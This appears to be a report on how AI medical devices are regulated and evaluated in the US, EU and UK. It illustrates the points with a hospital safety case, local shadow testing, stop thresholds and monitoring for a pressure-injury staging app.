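Few AI devices on the American market seem to have been tested in trials. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device that FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 and linked 34 (2.5%) to registered prospective trials. Twelve had results posted in the trial registry, 12 had peer-reviewed publications, and 3 (0.2%) had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only 3 of the 34 trials. The number of authorised devices has since grown to more than 1,500, according to Pearl (2026) in *Federal action could unlock AI's power for millions of patients*.

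The researchers first used a program to search PubMed, a database of medical papers, for each device or manufacturer together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They then collected the ClinicalTrials.gov numbers from FDA's summary pages for 510(k) devices and searched PubMed for papers that cited those numbers.

This method finds trials that a manufacturer mentioned to FDA, but it can easily miss one that a university or hospital started later. MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial, seems to be an example. FDA has cleared Transpara, the program MASAI tested, yet Abulibdeh and colleagues list no trial conducted in a single country outside the United States, even though they cite an early MASAI paper in their introduction. The first PubMed search might also have missed the trial, since a paper about interval cancers need not contain any of the search terms. The researchers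 acknowledge that they may have missed companies' internal studies, unregistered studies, and trials mentioned on summary pages they couldn't read in full.

The researchers describe all 34 trials as prospective, but they class 4 of them as retrospective in their breakdown. They counted a trial as patient-centred only if its primary outcome was patient-centred, so a trial with accuracy as its primary outcome and deaths as a secondary outcome would have counted as an accuracy study. They classed 28 of the 34 trials as accuracy studies.

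The gap is too large for these problems to explain. Even if the search found only one trial in ten, about three quarters of the devices would have no registered trial. But not every device needs a trial. FDA's list includes software that only sharpens or measures images, and nobody would expect a mortality trial of each. Abulibdeh and colleagues didn't sort the devices by risk or by how independently they operate, so we can't tell how many of the 1,357 should have had an outcome trial. They also didn't compare them with devices that don't use AI, which may have similar gaps.

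Most of the 34 trials found were small. Nine had fewer than 100 participants, and another 16 had between 100 and 500. Only nine trials reported results for subgroups, and companies sponsored 32 of the 34.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose testing a device on diverse stored data before clearance, then running a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance and an outcome trial of at least 2,000 afterwards. The order is sensible, but fixed numbers suit some devices much better than others. A study of 500 wounds with the same mix as the Daejeon training photographs would include about 163 deep ones. If the app made no critical errors, the upper bound on their rate among deep wounds would be 1.8%, much lower than the pilot's. An outcome trial of 2,000 patients could detect a fall in poor outcomes from 20% to 15% if researchers randomised patients individually, but it would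 be too small to detect the fall from 2% to 1% that the Nairobi team planned for.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, classifies software by the harm a wrong answer could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A wound app could plausibly be in class IIb, because an untreated deep wound may require surgery. A notified body must review devices in all three classes before they can carry the CE mark and be sold.

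The manufacturer must write a clinical evaluation, which sets out all the clinical evidence for the device's intended use. The law doesn't fix the amount of evidence, so the manufacturer must state how much is appropriate and justify it, and the notified body can disagree. The evidence may come from the manufacturer's own studies, published research, or data on another device that the manufacturer can show is equivalent. A new clinical study is generally required only for implants and class III devices, and even then there are exceptions.

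EU guidance divides software evaluation into three parts. For a wound app, the company would show that the four stages are a medically valid way to describe pressure injuries, that the software processes photographs correctly and reliably, and that its answers are accurate for the intended patients when the intended users take the pictures. Published research could settle the first part. The Daejeon pilot would contribute evidence for the third, but a reviewer could reasonably ask for other hospitals, more deep wounds and a stronger reference standard. The company also needs a plan for collecting clinical data after launch.

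The AI Act adds further duties. It classifies AI in a medical device as high-risk if a notified body must review the device, which would include a wound app in class IIa or above. The manufacturer must use relevant and sufficiently representative data, keep records, and design the product so that people can oversee it and guard against automation bias, which the Act specifically mentions. The Act does not require a trial showing that patients benefit.

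The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028, and in December it also proposed changes to the device rules. A company planning a launch therefore needs to check the current text of both laws.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates medical devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces them. Some diagnostic software falls into class I, the lowest class, depending on what its maker claims it can do. The maker of a class I device must hold clinical evidence, but it declares the device compliant itself and then registers it with the MHRA. A company could therefore sell a class I app after a small study without any outside body judging whether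 the study was adequate.

The MHRA has long planned to move much of this software into higher risk classes. Great Britain also accepts many devices with an EU CE mark, so some apps sold there have been through the stricter European review. Rules for generative AI are less settled. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that American and British regulators at a conference in Boston discussed frameworks better suited to these products.

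Permission to sell an app doesn't mean that the National Health Service (NHS) will buy it. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on what to use, and its evidence standards for digital products are higher for those that diagnose or guide treatment than for those that only provide information. For a diagnostic app, NICE looks for good studies that support the maker's claims, evidence from settings relevant to British care, and a comparison of the app's costs and benefits with those of current practice. The standards are not law, and a hospital can buy an authorised app without a NICE recommendation.

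NICE can also recommend a promising product for a limited time while the NHS collects the missing evidence. In 2025 it did this for DERM, the skin cancer tool, for three years. In 2023 it recommended that software that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays be used only for research. A conditional recommendation is a sensible use of early evidence if somebody collects the rest and NICE is willing to withdraw its support. Otherwise the app may become part of routine care without any further evidence.

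### Tools built and used in one hospital

A small study is most likely to be the only evidence for an AI tool when a hospital builds the tool itself, because the rules for commercial products may not apply. Many American academic hospitals are developing their own AI, and most consider it exempt from FDA oversight, according to Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*. They reason that the FDA's authority covers only companies that market products across state lines, an interpretation that serves the hospitals' interests.

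In 2026, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argued that Congress should write specific rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He thinks these tools should be regulated, but not as commercial devices. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* summarises his argument and reports that the three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

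In the EU, a hospital may make a device for its own patients without a CE mark if it works under a suitable quality system, publishes a declaration about the device, and reviews experience from its use. The device must still meet the general safety and performance requirements. The hospital must also justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs as well, and it can't pass the device on to another organisation. In Great Britain, device law largely doesn't apply to an app that a hospital makes and uses only within its own organisation, because the hospital isn't placing it on the market.

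A reasonable argument for lighter rules is that a hospital that trains an app on its own patients and cameras avoids many of the problems of moving software to a new place, and can correct mistakes quickly. But the people who built the app often also judge it, and they may have only a few dozen cases. An independent specialist who sets the reference standard and a safety committee with the power to stop the app would solve part of this problem at modest cost.

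### What authorisation means

Authorisation allows a company to sell an app for a stated intended use. In most cases, a reviewer has also judged that the evidence was good enough for that use. Authorisation doesn't mean that the app improves patients' health, is more accurate than the nurses in a particular hospital, or works for patients outside its intended use. A hospital should ask which version was authorised and for what use, because "FDA-cleared" on a brochure may refer to a different version from the one its staff will use. It should also read the data behind the decision.

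Regulators have reasons for not requiring an outcome trial of every tool. American law requires FDA to ask for the least burdensome evidence that will answer the question, and European law allows the amount of evidence to vary with the device and its intended use. FDA's discussion paper compares AI with doctors, who qualify without being tested on every situation they might face and then practice under supervision and periodic review. Even Abulibdeh and colleagues, who want more trials, acknowledge that software may change faster than a trial can test it.

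These reasons are weaker when a nurse sees the app's answer before she decides. A test on stored images can't measure how she responds to the app's errors. Neither can a comparison with a predicate device if nobody studied how nurses used that device.

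## The hospital's safety case, local testing and monitoring

A hospital that wants to introduce an authorised app for staging pressure injuries still has to decide whether its own nurses can use it safely on its wards. The work has six steps, and each needs a named person in charge.

| Step | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| 1. State the intended use on these wards and get the maker's safety evidence | The lead wound care nurse, with the purchasing team |
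| 2. List the hazards and draft the safety case | The clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in managing risks from software |
| 3. Test the app in shadow mode | A wound specialist and a data analyst |
| 4. Start with a few named users | The ward managers |
| 5. Check results and collect incident reports | A monitoring lead |
| 6. Assess every update | The clinical safety officer, using test results from the maker |

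A 2025 draft from the Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to put one person in charge of monitoring and to have that person report regularly to the clinical director. In the EU, the manufacturer bears most of the formal legal responsibility, while hospital departments monitor performance and report incidents, according to *Post-Market Surveillance for AI in Medical Imaging*. Many hospitals may not know this. According to a figure cited in AuntMinnieEurope's *12 key points to remember for AI deployment*, only 29% of hospitals, departments and clinicians using medical AI consider themselves familiar with the EU rules.

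### The NHS standards, AMLAS and BS 30440

In England, two NHS standards cover the risks of health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. The current versions, 4.2 and 3.2, date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The main documents are a risk management plan, a hazard log and a safety case report. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires the manufacturer's log to track each hazard from discovery to monitoring, with a date or version number for every change. Under NHS guidance, hospitals should check that the manufacturer complies with DCB0129, do their own risk assessment, and not adopt a product that does not meet the standards.

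NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards* calls compliance mandatory, but health bodies currently have a legal duty only to "have regard to" the standards. NHS England expects future versions to require compliance under newer powers. All 11 focus groups it held in 2025 with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers named AI as a gap in the standards, and participants considered enforcement too weak.

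Two other documents help to fill the gap. AMLAS, from the University of York, is a method for building a safety case for a machine learning model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) set out the first version, and *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) gives a peer-reviewed account. AMLAS has six stages, which cover the model's role in the wider system, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the testing and the deployment. At the second stage, for example, a developer would turn "don't miss deep wounds" into a testable requirement, such as that the app call no more than 5% of Stage 3 and Stage 4 wounds shallow in photographs taken under ward lighting. The developer does most of this work because the hospital has neither the training data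 nor the model, but the hospital can ask to see the result.

BS 30440 is a British standard for validating healthcare AI, written so that an auditor can check whether a product complies. The current edition, BSI's *Validation framework for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) within healthcare* (2023), suggests that hospitals make certification a condition of purchase. A certificate would save the hospital some checking of the maker's evidence, but it can't show how well the app works with the hospital's own phones, nurses and patients.

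### Building the safety case

A safety case begins with a claim that evidence could prove wrong, such as "On these three wards, nurses using version 3.1 of the app record fewer deep wounds as shallow than nurses staging by eye." The claim "The app is safe" is too vague to test.

The argument connects the claim to the evidence. In this example, the nurse records her own assessment of the wound's stage before she opens the app, and a specialist examines the wound whenever her assessment and the app's differ on whether it is deep. A deep wound can therefore go unnoticed only if both the nurse and the app classify it as shallow. The evidence would be the nurses' and the app's assessments of the same deep wounds, and records showing that the specialist came.

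Suppose the hospital assesses 5,000 pressure injuries a year and 500 of them are deep. Nurses call 100 of the deep ones shallow, and the app calls 50 of them shallow.

| 500 deep wounds | App: deep | App: shallow |
|---|---|---|
| **Nurse: deep** | 370 | 30 |
| **Nurse: shallow** | 80 | 20 |

The specialist sees the 110 deep wounds that the nurse and the app classify differently. That leaves 20 deep wounds a year unnoticed, compared with 100 before the hospital had the app.

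This argument depends on several assumptions. One is that the nurse and the app mostly make different mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only about 10 of the same wounds. But dead tissue or a bad angle can mislead both, so the example assumes 20, and at worst the nurses would also miss all 50 of the wounds that the app misses. The argument also assumes that a specialist has enough time. If the nurse and the app also disagree on 10% of the 4,500 shallow wounds, she will have 560 wounds to review each year, or about 11 a week. If she doesn't work at weekends, there will be no safeguard on those days.

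The hazard is that a nurse records a deep wound as shallow, so the patient gets a dressing while dead tissue stays in the wound. The hazard log breaks this hazard down by cause.

| Cause | Safeguard | Remaining risk | Can a pilot supply the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The photograph hides the wound's depth | The app rejects blurred pictures and the nurse inspects the wound from several angles | A sharp picture from a misleading angle | Partly: it can count retakes |
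| The model misreads a good photograph | The nurse stages the wound first and a specialist settles disagreements | Nurse and app make the same mistake | No: too few deep wounds |
| The app has no category for the wound, such as a deep tissue injury | The nurse completes a checklist before opening the app | The nurse doesn't recognise the injury | Partly: it can show whether nurses use the checklist |
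| The nurse stops making a careful assessment of her own | The record keeps her first answer | She enters a quick guess | No: habits take longer to form |
| The photograph goes into the wrong patient's record | The nurse scans the patient's wristband | She scans the wrong one | Mostly: observers can test this task |
| An update changes the app's answers | The hospital retests before accepting it | The maker changes the app without notice | No |

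A pilot with 12 deep wounds would produce about one app error at these rates, far too few to estimate how often the nurse and the app are both wrong about the same wound. The hospital should mark that box "unknown" and name the study that will fill it. It should not enter zero even if the pilot found no critical errors, because so few cases could produce none even when the true rate is high.

### Testing the app locally

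Shadow mode is the safest way to gather some of the missing evidence. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester used it to decide how to set up a chest X-ray tool. The tool can detect 124 findings, and each hospital has to choose which ones move an X-ray to the front of the queue. With the 18 important findings most strongly linked to cancer, the tool flagged 90.8% of known lung cancers and 10.8% of X-rays from ordinary GP referrals. With all 41 findings that the supplier and clinicians had rated as high priority, it flagged 97.3% of the cancers and 37.9% of the referrals, which would have meant about 3,700 more urgent readings in two months. The clinicians chose 32 findings, which flagged 95.9% of the cancers and 21.6% of the referrals.

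All three versions used the same authorised software, so a hospital that copies the software but not the settings can't expect the same results. The sensitivity figures are also somewhat inflated, because they come from 1,282 past patients whose radiologists had already reported something abnormal on the X-ray. They therefore don't show whether the tool finds cancers that radiologists miss. The team assumed that 1% of the referred patients had a detectable cancer, without checking their diagnoses. Some of the researchers are affiliated with the companies that supplied the AI and the platform it ran on.

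In the wound example, three months in shadow mode would cover about 1,250 wounds, 125 of them deep. Nurses would stage each wound as usual and photograph it. A specialist would then examine it without knowing the nurse's or the app's answer, which would take 208 hours at ten minutes a wound. If the nurse and the app both missed the same 5 of the 125 deep wounds, the confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 1.3% to 9.1%, or from 7 to 45 missed wounds a year. That range is wide, but even its upper end is well below the 100 that nurses miss each year without the app. The test would support the claim, provided that nurses assess wounds just as carefully once they can see the app's answers.

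A local test can also end a project. Radiologists at a breast screening unit in Derby and Burton tested AI on their own service's mammograms. AuntMinnieEurope's *Study: AI still not ready for routine use in mammography* (2025) reports that the AI recalled more women than the human readers did and missed significantly more cancers.

### A limited start

The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, builds imaging software and introduces it in phases. According to *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), staff first check that the right images reach the software and that it processes them fast enough. Volunteer radiologists then try it in their normal work. If that goes well, everyone at one site gets access, and other sites may follow.

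The wound app could start on three wards that see about 40 pressure injuries a week, with 20 named nurses and only when the specialist is on duty. The nurses also need a fallback for when the app fails, which is to stage the injury by eye on the ordinary form and call the specialist if in doubt. A fallback takes staff time. When software that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed at Mayo, specialists had to outline them from scratch, and the median time rose from 19 minutes to 44.

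*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting one threshold for a warning and another for stopping. The hospital should write both down before staff start using the app, because people who have spent months on a project will find reasons to continue.

| What staff find | Investigate | Stop using the app |
|---|---|---|
| Deep wounds that nurse and app both called shallow | 1 | 3 in a month, or any that seriously harms a patient |
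| Wounds without an answer, out of 40 a week | 9 or more | 9 or more for two weeks running |
| Specialist reviews not done within a day | 1 in a week | 3 in a week |
| A change of software version that nobody approved | | Any |

In this example, nurses on these three wards miss about three deep wounds a month without the app. If staff find three missed deep wounds in a month with the app, the true number is probably higher, since they won't find them all, and the app is no longer giving the expected benefit.

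The limit of 9 unanswered wounds is based on probability. If the app normally gives no answer for 10% of wounds, chance alone will produce 9 or more in about 1.6% of weeks, which is less than once a year. If the rate rises to 25%, the count will reach 9 in 70% of weeks. Factories use the same approach, called statistical process control, to tell ordinary variation from a real change. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to use it for medical AI.

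### Monitoring

The easiest check is to count how often the app runs. Mayo has 17 of its own imaging tools in use, and weekly counts for two of them fell to zero. One maps nerve fibres in brain scans. Somebody had changed the label on a type of scan, so the hospital's software no longer sent those scans to the tool. The other outlines the prostate for radiotherapy planning, and it stopped receiving images after a change to the hospital's computer systems. Cook and colleagues noticed both failures from a weekly email and charts of the counts. They ran the first tool on request until they had fixed the routing, and retired the second because another model already did the same job. An accuracy check would have missed both failures because the tools were producing no results to check.

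To find wrong answers, someone has to examine wounds independently. Suppose the specialist checks a random 2% of the hospital's 5,000 wounds each year, and the app makes a critical error, defined here as calling a deep wound shallow, on 1% of all wounds. She would check 100 wounds and could expect to find one of the app's 50 errors, with a 37% chance of finding none. If the error rate doubled to 2%, she would still have a 40% chance of finding no more than one, so a check of this size would often miss the change.

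Checking only the wounds on which nurse and app disagree, which the specialist sees anyway, would miss the errors that both make. In the example, those reviews would reveal 30 of the app's 50 critical errors. The nurse made the other 20 too, and only those reach the patient uncorrected, so the hospital would wrongly conclude that its safeguard caught every error. Even the random check would find one of these shared errors only about once every two and a half years.

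Checking more of the high-risk wounds finds more errors for the same effort. These might be wounds where the app had low confidence or that haven't improved after a week. Suppose 500 wounds a year are high-risk and account for 25 of the 50 errors.

| Wounds checked each year | Specialist's time | Critical errors she can expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 17 hours | 1 |
| 500 at random | 83 hours | 5 |
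| 100 high-risk | 17 hours | 5 |
| All 500 high-risk | 83 hours | 25 |
| 100 at random and 100 high-risk | 33 hours | 6 |

The last option is a sensible compromise. The hospital still needs the random sample because high-risk checks can't give the overall error rate and miss kinds of error that nobody expected. The specialist should examine each wound on the day the nurse stages it, before seeing the recorded stage.

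Some errors are discovered only later, when a "Stage 2" wound turns out to need surgery. Each month the monitoring lead could list every patient whose wound was recorded as shallow and who, within a month, had dead tissue removed, developed a wound infection or had the wound restaged as deeper. The specialist would check the first photograph to judge whether the wound was already deep. Many will have been shallow at first and worsened later, as pressure injuries do. The list should include patients who have gone home or to a nursing home, so the hospital needs an arrangement with community nurses.

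The hospital can't rely on staff to report these cases unprompted. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that incident reporting is probably not enough, because people rarely report problems with medical devices. It suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays an AI has cleared. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 study, describes current monitoring in radiology as often manual, reactive and inconsistent. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) gives NHS departments step-by-step advice.

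### Software updates

Evidence gathered before an update still applies if the update changes nothing between the photograph and the nurse's decision. A repair to the login page, for example, needs only a quick check. A new model, a different cut-off or a redesigned results screen needs new tests, and so does a new phone, even if the app stays the same.

A newer version of an AI tool may be better at one task and no better at another. AuntMinnieEurope's *Attention turns to value of AI updates in breast screening* covers a January 2026 study in which Marthe Larsen, Solveig Hofvind and colleagues ran two versions of Transpara on the same Norwegian mammograms. The older version, 1.7, was the one tested in the MASAI trial. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the figures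 were 44.5% and 45.0%, so the update brought no improvement on the cancers radiologists most needed help finding. A screening programme would also want to know how many healthy women got the highest score from each version.

A hospital can make the same kind of comparison by keeping the photographs from its shadow test, with the specialist's answers, and running every new version on them. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes how British researchers did this with a national set of test mammograms that more than 1,200 human readers had assessed. The hospital should compare the results for individual wounds as well as the totals. If both versions miss 10 of 100 deep wounds, the new one may have corrected six old mistakes and made six others, and the six new mistakes could all be on dark skin. The maker shouldn't have access to the photographs, because it might train the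 next version on them.

In the United States, a company can get some future updates approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will retrain and test the model, what results the new version must achieve, and what could go wrong. FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The company can then release updates that follow the plan without submitting a new application. A plan for a wound app might allow retraining on new photographs if the retrained app still finds at least 90% of deep wounds in a fixed test. Extending the app to burns would normally fall outside the plan and need a new review.

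Such a plan determines what the company may release, but the hospital still has to decide whether the update works on its wards. Its contract should therefore require advance notice, the test results and a way to return to the previous version. *PRIME 2.0* recommends repeating all the pre-launch tests whenever developers refine a model. In England, DCB0160 covers modified systems as well as new ones.

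### Incidents and recalls

FDA cautions that incident reports about devices often lack detail and can't establish by themselves that a device was at fault. In June 2025, for example, it received a report that Sonio Detect, software that reads prenatal ultrasound scans, had mislabelled parts of a fetus. Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026) adds that the report mentioned no harm to a patient and that Samsung Medison, which owns the software, said it didn't indicate a safety problem. The report was one of at least 1,401 about devices with AI between 2021 and October 2025.

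A hospital can make its reports more useful by saving the photograph, the software version, the app's answer, the nurse's first answer and what happened to the patient. It should send each report to the maker and the regulator. American hospitals can also send reports to ECRI, a patient safety organisation that opened its network to AI-related reports in August (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

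Warnings also come from the maker. In October 2025 the company behind DermaSensor, the skin cancer device that had done well in a trial at 22 clinics, began a recall because some devices might not meet specifications and could give incorrect results or delay a referral. RecallCheck's *FDA Recall #Z-0583-2026* (2025) lists nine affected units out of 343, and a trial of properly working devices can't reveal a fault in nine others. In Britain, according to MHRA's *Field Safety Notices* (2026), anyone who receives a safety notice from a manufacturer "must always act on it". A hospital can't act on such a notice unless it knows which units and software versions it has. The same is true of phone apps, although DermaSensor analyses reflected light and doesn't read photographs.

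The first year after authorisation needs the closest attention. A 2025 study of 950 FDA-authorised AI devices, reported by Healthcare Dive, found that 60 had been recalled, some more than once. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) studied 903 authorised AI devices and similarly found that those with missing information on supporting clinical studies were more likely to be recalled.

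### What patients should be told

A nurse can explain the app in a few sentences: "This app suggests how deep your wound is. I make my own assessment first, and a specialist checks the wound if the app's answer is different. The app and I can both be wrong. If you'd rather I didn't use it, I'll assess the wound without it." Patients should also know where the hospital keeps the photograph and whether the company can use it for training. This applies in shadow mode too, because the hospital still takes and stores the photograph.

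The nurse shouldn't promise to catch the app's mistakes, since human review misses some of them. Patients and their families can help if they know whom to call and what to look for, such as a wound that smells, hurts more or gets bigger. If the specialist later finds that a deep wound was recorded as shallow, the hospital should tell the patient what happened and what it will do about it. English law requires this when the mistake has caused significant harm.
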